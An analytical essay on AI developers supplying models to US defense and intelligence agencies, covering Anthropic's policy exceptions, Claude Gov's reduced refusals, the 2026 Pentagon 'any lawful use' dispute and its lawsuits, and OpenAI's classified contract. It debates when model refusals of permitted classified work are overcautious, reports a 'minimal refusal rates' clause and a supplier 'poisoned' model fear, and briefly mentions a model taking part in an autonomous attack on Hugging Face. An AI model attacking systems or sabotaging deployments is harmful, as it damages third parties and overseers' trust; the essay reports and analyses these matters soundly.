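Government bodies were also testing Claude in 2024. The UK's AI Safety Institute examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Anthropic says in its complaint that it became the first frontier developer to work with the US Energy Department on evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment. Selling to intelligence agencies evidently didn't prevent this testing. But other bodies did the tests, so they are little evidence of how an agency behaves when it is both buyer and tester.

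### The exceptions for selected agencies

Anthropic would see almost nothing of how agencies used Claude, so it had to decide beforehand which customers to trust and with what. Its ordinary rules would forbid much of what a spy agency does. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* bans customers from making tools to intercept communications, breaking into networks without permission, and tracking people without their consent, all of which are part of the NSA's work. A clause in the policy therefore lets Anthropic agree on different limits with "certain governmental customers" if it judges that the limits and safeguards are adequate. The clause was already in the June 2024 version and has remained in the policy through later revisions.

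Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, a post from that month, explained that the first exceptions let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity, which might open "a window for diplomacy". The bans on disinformation campaigns, designing or using weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations remained.

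An agency had to qualify. In Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* the company listed what it considers:

- whether the model suits the proposed use
- what the agency's legal authorities are
- how willing the agency is to keep talking to Anthropic
- what safeguards it has against misuse and mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight it is under

The last three partly make up for what Anthropic can't observe. Because it will never see the prompts, it has good reason to ask whether a legislature or an inspector might. But Anthropic makes these judgments itself and does not say which agencies have passed, so outsiders can't check how strict it is.

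The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a grade in Anthropic's policy for matching safeguards to a model's dangers. Level 3 is for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that show low-level autonomous capabilities. The limit was a real restraint, at least on paper, because an agency that wanted looser rules could get them only with a less dangerous model. It was still on Anthropic's website in December 2025, although the company had been releasing its strongest models under Level 3 protections since May. Read literally, the exceptions did not cover those models.

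The limits that agencies actually worked under were loosening, and by January 2026 they no longer ruled out offensive hacking.

| Use | Ordinary customers | Selected agencies, June 2024 | Claude Gov, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzing foreign intelligence | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Offensive hacking | Banned | Banned if "malicious" | Allowed |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Banned | Banned | Banned |
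| Lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Anthropic may never have considered a government's lawful hacking "malicious", in which case the change is smaller than it looks. But the company says in its complaint that it worked with the Defense Department to modify the restrictions to help the department use Claude. The department wanted looser restrictions and got some of what it wanted through negotiation, well before its public dispute with Anthropic.

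### Claude Gov and fewer refusals

A model may refuse a task even when the customer's contract allows it. Anthropic addressed such refusals in Claude Gov, a set of models it announced in June 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and better understand intelligence and defense documents, important languages and dialects, and cybersecurity data. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, credited "real-world feedback" from the customers, as Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported.

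The adjustment seems right for refusals that concern secret documents. A commercial model can't verify who is using it. If somebody pastes a report marked Secret into a public website, a leak is a likely explanation and a refusal is reasonable. On a classified network, an analyst may handle fifty such reports in a morning. Refusing to process them protects nobody, and the analyst will go back to doing the work by hand.

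It is harder to say this about refusals that concern what the user wants to do. Anthropic mentioned only classified information in its 2025 announcement. Nine months later, in the complaint, it described Claude Gov as less prone to refuse requests that would be prohibited in a civilian context, and gave military operations and threat analysis as examples. The setting gives the model less information about whether to help with these requests, because a security clearance shows that an officer can be trusted with secrets but doesn't show that the operation he is planning is lawful or wise.

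Anthropic also relies more on refusals on a classified network, because few of its other safeguards operate there. But the agency has its own controls, such as lawyers, inspectors general and congressional committees. They have information that a model lacks, including who the user is and what the law permits that person to do. A lawyer who can look up the authorization is better placed to judge whether a surveillance request is legal than a model given one paragraph of text. However, inspectors and committees mostly act after the fact, while a refusal comes before any harm.

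Anthropic states that Claude Gov went through "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models, but a model that refuses less should score differently on some of those tests. Anthropic published no refusal rates with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether the model became more willing only to summarize classified reports or also to answer questions about, say, making nerve agents. The two are hard to separate, because an analyst who follows a foreign chemical weapons program has legitimate reasons to ask how such weapons work.

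Claude Gov supports the claim that buyers want fewer refusals, but it is weak evidence that reducing them made anybody less safe. The change corrected a mistake in how Claude handled classified documents. In operations, it left the agency to make a judgment that Anthropic had made before, and whether safety suffered depends on the agency's own controls, which are mostly secret.

### The charge of inconsistency

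Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought the industry was not taking safety seriously enough. When the company announced the deal with Palantir, some people who had admired its concern for safety were dismayed.

The critics' practical objection was that Anthropic could not guarantee how agencies would use Claude on hardware it neither controlled nor inspected. Anthropic chose customers partly by their willingness to talk, which looked to the critics like lip service. They also suspected that "safety" had quietly come to mean preventing only unintended harm, such as a model's mistakes, and that harm a customer intended was now acceptable. Scientific American later asked whether safety-first is still a coherent identity for a company whose technology is part of classified military operations. By July 2025, Anthropic was also expanding access to Claude at Lawrence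 Livermore National Laboratory, whose work includes nuclear deterrence.

Anthropic responds that it never promised to stay away from governments. In the 2024 post, it argued that AI could help elected governments serve their people and "promote peace and security". In the complaint, it calls its safety principles "fully compatible" with responsible use by the Defense Department. A defender could add that agencies would have got a language model from another company anyway, and that a supplier that sets some conditions may be better than one that sets fewer. Meta was opening Llama to defense contractors at about the same time.

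This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a safety-minded company must refuse all military and intelligence work, but it doesn't answer the practical objection. In court, Anthropic stressed that its usage policy gives it no special ability to "control, oversee, or second-guess" government operations. This was a good answer to the Pentagon's accusation of meddling, but in giving it Anthropic conceded what critics had said about enforcement. In 2024 Anthropic had also committed to regularly evaluating its partnerships and their effects, but it didn't promise to publish the findings.

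The charge of lip service has held up less well. According to the complaint, the Defense Department worked under the usage policy without raising a problem until the fall of 2025, when it asked for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two of its limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The refusal led to the supply-chain designation that Amodei, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, promised to fight in court. A company that kept its conditions only for show would hardly have accepted that consequence. But by its own account, Anthropic had "largely agreed" to drop its other limits.

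## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over any lawful use

Anthropic's dispute was with the Defense Department as a whole, not with the NSA or another intelligence agency acting alone. Hegseth and Emil Michael, his under secretary for research and engineering, ran the negotiations and made the threats. The case is therefore good evidence of how a very large national security customer treats a supplier's usage limits, but weaker evidence about the intelligence agencies.

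### From the contract to the demand

In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build AI into the department's work. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards of the same size, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The department had cleared Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June, and in August Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

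The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a term allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". (Hegseth's January 2026 memo uses the equivalent phrase "any lawful use".) Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

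Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Michael traded emails and draft contract language from December to early March. According to a summary of the emails by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers if it wanted to.

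Anthropic also offered to allow exceptions to the two limits. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders, at a meeting on December 4, described a process in which the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. In his memo justifying the designation, he turned this into a claim that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Michael was partly right, however, because granting exceptions by telephone would give the company a say in operations, at least in the two areas the limits cover.

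### The Venezuela operation

According to press reports, American forces used Claude through Palantir's software in the January 2026 operation in Venezuela in which they captured President Nicolás Maduro. Claude's role in the operation is not public.

Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology "during a time of active military operations". He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor that supports the department's operations. The court's order names neither the operation nor the vendor, but the description fits the reports about Venezuela and Palantir.

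Anthropic denies that it objected. Before the department took any action against the company, Amodei told officials that he had no objection to that use of Claude. In a public statement on February 26, he wrote that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". It is unclear from the government's record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, doubted that the operation was legal, or meant something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use, which he said the company's terms clearly permitted. So this was at most an awkward question, but Michael listed it among his reasons for calling Anthropic a threat to national security.

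### The ultimatum

Amodei and Hegseth met on February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. The government has not disputed Heck's account of the meeting.

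Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs, and take Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

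Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump gave his order to stop using Anthropic's products and allowed the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. That ban would have covered, for example, an aircraft parts maker that uses Claude to answer customer emails.

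The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page memo is dated March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received its letter on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Civilian agencies had moved faster, with the Treasury and the State Department dropping Claude within days and the agency that manages the nuclear stockpile telling its teams to pause work that used it.

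### Two lawsuits and two answers

Hegseth's designation rested on two laws. Challenges under one of them can go only to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 provision for defense systems, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
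| First ruling | March 26: blocked the designation, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on business | April 8: refused to block the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on nearly every claim | September 25: for the department, 2–1 |
| Latest known status | Government appealed the March injunction; both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13; no decision by November 20 |

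The California injunction restored the status quo from before Trump's post. It did not require the department to use Claude, and the department could still change suppliers by lawful means.

In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She relied largely on timing. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while the department granted the company clearances and praised its product, and nobody in the government had called them a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The officials also kept changing their explanation. After dropping the claim that Anthropic could shut Claude off in the middle of an operation, they argued that it might supply a "poisoned" new version. They said it could do this secretly whatever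 the contract allowed, which Lin took to mean that accepting their terms would not have spared the company. She also found that Hegseth had denied Anthropic due process and had failed to consider milder measures, as the law requires. Anthropic lost only its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The D.C. judges gave much more weight to the military's judgment. In April they declined to block the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the department's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At the May hearing, two of the three judges were worried about the technology itself. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court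 Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The main question was whether a supplier must intend harm to count as a supply-chain risk. The 2018 act covers the risk that someone will "sabotage" a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that these words describe hostile states and other bad actors. The majority disagreed, taking "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, so that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, objecting that on this reading any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds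 unreasonable becomes a certain risk. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, sets out both readings in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and strongly prefers Henderson's.

The courts disagree partly because of the statutes. The 2010 law concerns an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, which fits a contractor with unwelcome terms much less easily than "manipulate" does. The government made a similar point in September when it told the D.C. judges that the two designations were distinct actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But on free speech, the courts reached opposite conclusions from the same events. The D.C. majority held that the designation came from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s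 “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

For now, the department can bar Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Other agencies can buy from Anthropic, and a defense contractor can use Claude for unrelated customers. This could change if the full D.C. Circuit takes the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to, because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

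### Who should set the limits

The government's case is about accountability, since the president and Congress are elected and Anthropic is not. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this argument more calmly than Trump or Hegseth did. Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objects when a vendor that the military depends on "reserv[es] control" over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what they may do with the tool.

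This argument would apply under any administration. A company with different politics might forbid the use of its model to defend a particular ally, or for border enforcement that voters had just endorsed. Short rules also leave a lot to interpret. For example, it is unclear whether a ban on mass surveillance would stop an analyst from tracing a foreign plot through the phone records of 10,000 Americans. The analyst would want to know before starting, and would not want the supplier's lawyers to decide.

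Anthropic had a different argument for each of its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. Its argument about weapons was mainly an engineering judgment that Claude wasn't reliable enough for that use. Anthropic knows a good deal about how Claude fails, and a manufacturer can decline to certify its product for a particular use without setting government policy. But the department tests the models too, and the argument weakens as they improve. If a later Claude made fewer targeting errors than soldiers do, Anthropic would need another reason to refuse.

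The argument against using Claude for surveillance applies even if Claude makes no mistakes. An agency can buy Americans' location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. Human analysts reading those records could closely follow perhaps a few hundred people, but a model could follow millions, and every step would still be legal. The ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a brief supporting Anthropic, argues that existing law is inadequate for this kind of surveillance. If so, Congress should change the law, but that doesn't explain why a company must help with the surveillance in the meantime.

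The two sides disagree less than their public statements suggest. Amodei, Thayer and Judge Lin all accept that the department may choose another supplier and that Anthropic may decline to sell. They differ over what the government may do to a company that wants to sell on conditions. The department was entitled to reject Anthropic's conditions, and it reasonably worried about relying on a supplier that might dispute what they meant. It could have addressed that worry by not renewing the contract. Trying to stop every company that sells to the military from doing business with Anthropic did nothing more to protect the department's systems. Lawfare reached a similar view before the litigation began. It accepted that Claude raised some concerns about vendor reliability but found serious legal problems in what Trump and Hegseth did. The D.C. Circuit has since rejected the legal part of that view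 for one of the two statutes.

### What the limits cost

The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic. Spread over two years, it came to $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of the $14 billion in annual revenue that the company was on course to earn as of February 2026. By April, its expected annual revenue had passed $30 billion.

The threat to Anthropic's other business was much larger. The company told the California court that if the government's measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 corporate customers contacted the company with worries about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These figures come from Anthropic,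 which needed to show harm, but the government did not rebut them.

Some of the publicity helped Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service notes that Claude became the most downloaded free app on Apple's American chart the day after Trump's order. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that it still had its federal contracts. Lin answered that this reflected her injunction. She is probably right about the contracts, but it is less clear that she is right about the valuation.

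The September ruling has revived part of the threat. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Even a contractor that doesn't consider Claude dangerous has reason to do this, because using one model for defense work and another for everything else is a nuisance, and the simplest way to prove that no Claude output has reached a Pentagon system is to stop using Claude altogether.

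### What other suppliers could learn

The department objected to Anthropic's limits only when it wanted to use Claude more widely. By then, other companies were offering similar models. A supplier that hopes to keep a condition should therefore expect to defend it again each time the contract expands, possibly with less bargaining power than it had at first.

A company also needs other customers to be able to refuse the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic could risk losing the Pentagon's money because it earned nearly all of its revenue elsewhere, and it could pay for two lawsuits. The kind of start-up In-Q-Tel backs, with one or two agencies as its main clients, would probably have given in by the February deadline, and outsiders might never have heard of the disagreement.

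It is less clear whether a supplier should argue in public. On Lin's account, the publicity brought on the punishment, and a quieter refusal might have ended in a deal or an orderly departure. The D.C. majority's account is that the refusal alone was enough to bring it on, so silence would not have protected Anthropic. Contractors may well keep quiet anyway. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that the September decision will make them more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. If so, the public will hear less about which limits the government has asked companies to remove.

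The majority's broad reading of "manipulate" may also cover how a model is trained. A future defense secretary could argue that training a model to refuse certain tasks fits the definition better than any contract term does, because it actually stops the model from functioning for those tasks, whereas a usage policy is only a promise. The court did not have to decide that question, but a developer that moves its limits from the contract into training can't assume that they will have more legal protection there. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warned that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

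The dispute supports one part of the argument against buyers as safety partners. The department wanted Claude badly enough to threaten to take it by law, and it would not let a supplier restrict how it used the model. But it was not opposing restraint in general, because nobody had asked it to support delaying a model's release or limiting anyone else. Cooperation on security continued despite the conflict. By April 17, Amodei and White House officials were holding what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks about Mythos, which the NSA was reportedly already using.

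Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of work the company thought unsafe, at least formally, but it restrained the Pentagon much less because other suppliers accepted the "any lawful use" term.

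## OpenAI and the other suppliers to classified networks

OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks on February 27, 2026, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Since 2024, Microsoft had been running OpenAI's models on a cloud built for top-secret work and offering them as its own service. The limits on an OpenAI model can therefore depend on who sells it and which agency buys it.

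### From Microsoft's isolated cloud to ChatGPT for civil servants

OpenAI used to ban military use of its models. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarizes a Wired story, based on unnamed sources, which reported that the Pentagon experimented with the models through Microsoft anyway, as early as 2023. If the story is right, the ban did little, because a reseller could still supply the models to the military.

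In May 2024, Microsoft deployed a GPT-4 model for US intelligence agencies on a cloud not connected to the internet. Microsoft had worked on the system for 18 months (Manson, 2024, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*). Like the classified copies of Claude, the model did not change as people used it. About 10,000 people could in theory use it, but the agencies still had to test and accredit it.

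Azure OpenAI Service received approval for Top Secret work in January 2025, according to Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025). The Pentagon's IL6 authorization followed in February, which allowed Microsoft to offer OpenAI's models at every level of classification, as Phillips (2025) announced in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*. Palantir, which had brought Claude onto classified networks, was an early customer. Microsoft promised agencies that OpenAI would not see their prompts, so OpenAI could see about as little of how agencies used its models as Anthropic could.

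GPT-4 was running a month before Amazon offered Claude to the intelligence community, which complicates Claude's reputation as the first language model on classified systems. But a model can be approved for classified work without being used for it. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, when the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025, Anthropic was the only one of the platform's original partners whose models were also part of the department's classified work.

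OpenAI's own government products began with unclassified work. ChatGPT Gov, launched in January 2025, is a customized version of ChatGPT that agencies run in Microsoft's commercial or government cloud (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI for Government followed in June 2025, with a Pentagon pilot worth up to $200 million. By March 2026 the Pentagon had committed only $2 million of that, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*.

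In February 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, where Google and xAI already had tools. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful uses". Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deployment.

The service that gave federal agencies access to GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 was also for unclassified work. It has a Moderate authorization from FedRAMP, the government's program for checking the security of cloud services. The authorization covers the service rather than any one model, so agencies could use GPT-5.6 a day after its public release on July 9. The Department of Health and Human Services opened several versions to all its staff later that month.

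According to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were still available to the government weeks after the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in an autonomous attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. FedRAMP's director said in July that he did not want companies with careless security in the federal market. But the government has little chance to delay a new model under a system that admits new models automatically, while on classified networks each new model has to wait for tests.

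| Offering | Main customers | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's isolated cloud, 2024 | Intelligence and defense agencies | Top Secret, from January 2025 |
| ChatGPT Gov, January 2025 | Agencies that host it themselves | Sensitive unclassified |
| OpenAI for Government's Pentagon pilot, June 2025 | The Pentagon's AI office | Unclassified until February 2026 |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, February 2026 | About 3 million military and civilian staff | Sensitive unclassified (Level 5) |
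| ChatGPT Enterprise with GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Civilian agencies, such as Health and Human Services | Sensitive unclassified |

OpenAI has since expanded what it offers governments for unclassified use. Under an agreement that runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028, governments pay no license fee and half the usual price for use, including use of the newer GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), every verified government body can also get Daybreak Blue, a service for cyber defenders. Agencies must apply separately for Daybreak Red, which helps users confirm that a weakness can be exploited. Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave NATO this access in November, and that NATO staff built and ran AI agents in an exercise with the company's help.

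### The limits OpenAI says it kept

The day after signing the classified contract, OpenAI published parts of it and claimed that it had "more guardrails than any previous agreement", including Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scoring. The first two are close to the limits Anthropic had refused to give up.

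The wording is different, though. Anthropic wanted bans that would apply even to lawful uses. OpenAI's contract lets the department use the models for "all lawful purposes" and mostly restates existing rules. For example, the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause forbids nothing if no law, regulation or policy requires human control of a given weapon, and the department writes that policy itself.

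OpenAI answers that the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes cannot loosen it. In the published passages, only the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is cited with a full date, and the sentence on human control has no date. The rest of the contract may resolve this, but outsiders can't check.

As first published, the surveillance terms banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On March 2, OpenAI announced a new clause barring the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance, even with commercially bought data. This limit seems to go beyond existing law, and it closes much of the legal gap Amodei had complained about. But it still covers only "deliberate" tracking, so an analyst who followed a foreign suspect's contacts and collected data on thousands of Americans along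 the way could argue that it didn't apply.

OpenAI puts more weight on its technical safeguards than on the wording. It runs the filters itself, can update them, and has security-cleared engineers and safety researchers involved in the work. If this works as described, OpenAI can see whether the department crosses a line, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov.

OpenAI also supplies the models only through the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon. A drone that must keep flying after an enemy jams its signal would need one, but a model in a data center could control a drone that stays in contact. A filter also cannot easily detect whether an agency collected a list of phone numbers legally. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms, which is a remedy any supplier has.

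### What the contracts show

The public knows more about these agreements because The Intercept sued for their release. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that cover the 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and how those contracts were later amended.

All four companies agreed to advise the department on its AI strategy as well as deliver software. In return, they may receive test data and briefings on military missions and threats. One stated aim is to refine their models for areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to hold seminars on responsible use.

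The companies also have to forecast the risks of their coming models, so that the department can "avoid strategic surprise". This is the part of the contracts closest to a safety partnership, because the department learns about dangers before it encounters them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products, and would rely on independent assessors. Her objection is a good reason to use independent assessments as well, but developers often know about a new ability first, and the department would be worse off without their forecasts. The published passages don't require anyone to delay a model because of a forecast.

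OpenAI's contract of February 27 also allows its engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. OpenAI presents such engineers as a safeguard in its public statement, but the contract describes their job as helping officials set up and use the system. An engineer whose job is to make a deployment succeed is not ideally placed to report that it has gone too far, although OpenAI says safety researchers will also be involved.

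The same contract has a section called "System Oversight" that might settle how much OpenAI can see, but the government blacked out all of it. The Google and xAI papers have no such section, but this is only weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

The most disputed passage, in one version of OpenAI's contract, calls for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that on February 6 both sides signed a document accepting a version with the same number as that one. OpenAI says that the department proposed the phrase in a draft, that the company rejected it, and that the signed contract doesn't include it.

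A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, took this back within hours, and days later said it was not final. The government had not produced the correct version when The Intercept published its report in September. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. Its spokesman said the phrase is in no "active" contract, which would be true even if the two sides had signed a contract containing the phrase and later replaced it.

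OpenAI's own account confirms that the department asked for the clause, whether or not OpenAI ever signed it. The documents don't describe which requests the models should stop refusing, so the clause could have covered requests involving secret documents, targeting or nearly anything else. The February 27 contract has a section with the same heading, but the government has redacted its text.

### Why the NSA was left out

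When OpenAI announced the stronger surveillance clause, it also said that the department's intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use its services. Altman said that serving them would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI gave no separate reason for the exclusion, but the NSA mainly intercepts communications, and the company was trying to calm fears about surveillance. A Pentagon contract would not normally cover the CIA either.

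The exclusion was still in force in May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. Classified clouds also lacked the chips needed to run the newest versions of ChatGPT. Intelligence officials hoped that a contract the NSA was negotiating with Anthropic would lead to one with OpenAI. No contract with OpenAI appears to have become public by early December, but one could exist in secret, since the Anthropic contract was itself to be classified.

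The exclusion may also be narrower than it sounds. Microsoft is approved to do Top Secret work for intelligence agencies, and in January 2026 it added GPT-5.2 to its Secret and Top Secret clouds, according to its *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026). OpenAI has not explained whether its promise about "our services" applies to models that Microsoft sells.

Poulson also found that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract to train U.S. Cyber Command staff when it announced the exclusion. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, so the contract doesn't break the promise. But Cyber Command is closely tied to the NSA, and Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, used to run both.

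The intelligence agencies were more willing than the Pentagon to accept some limits on how they used AI. The Inquirer reports that White House officials saw no need for "any lawful use" in the agencies' contracts, and that the agencies were comfortable with limits on surveilling Americans. The law already restricts the NSA and the CIA in this area, so they gave up little by accepting the limits. Their acceptance doesn't show how they would respond to a limit on foreign hacking.

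### Seven companies or eight

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to bring more companies' AI onto its classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists seven companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection. DefenseScoop also lists Oracle, for a total of eight. Neither explains the difference, but the Pentagon may have added Oracle after the first news reports.

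DefenseScoop and Martin also disagree about how highly classified the work is. The agreements cover IL6 and a stricter Level 7. DefenseScoop describes Level 7 as the level for Top Secret data, while Martin says both levels stop at Secret. DefenseScoop is more likely to be right, since IL6 already covers Secret data and a higher level would otherwise add little.

The announcement uses the phrase "lawful operational use", and the Inquirer reports that the companies accepted the "any lawful use" standard that Anthropic had resisted. Only four of the eight companies are potential replacements for Claude: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide the clouds, and Nvidia mainly makes chips. It was unclear in May which of the companies already had permission to operate on the networks.

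A supplier can sign a contract months before it has a working system. In March, xAI and OpenAI had signed contracts for classified work but their models were not ready, the blogger thezvi noted in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. OpenAI also needed a suitable cloud. That month it agreed to sell to agencies through Amazon, which hosts most of the intelligence community's classified models. Sriram (2026) reported in *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* that OpenAI could do this only because it had changed its agreement with Microsoft the previous fall.

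### What one refusal withholds

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, said in May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Having more suppliers protects the buyer if it suddenly loses one, and it also reduces the leverage any supplier has by refusing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude sorts 90 of every 100 intercepts correctly and the next-best model sorts 85. A refusal by Anthropic would deprive the agency of all 90 correct results if Claude is the only model on the network, but only 5 if the other model is there too. The agency would lose the same amounts if it withdrew Claude after discovering a hidden flaw, so having a second model also makes its own restraint easier.

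So competition weakens restraint by suppliers but makes it easier for a buyer to drop one bad model. The second effect disappears when all the leading models share the same danger, for example if each could hack into a bank. If the agency withdrew them all, it would lose the full 90, however many companies sold them.

A developer that is well ahead of the others keeps some leverage. The White House let the NSA keep using Anthropic's technology even after the May agreements, partly because the new model could run on the older chips the agencies had. If such a developer refuses an agency, the agency loses a capability it can't get elsewhere, at least until a competitor catches up.

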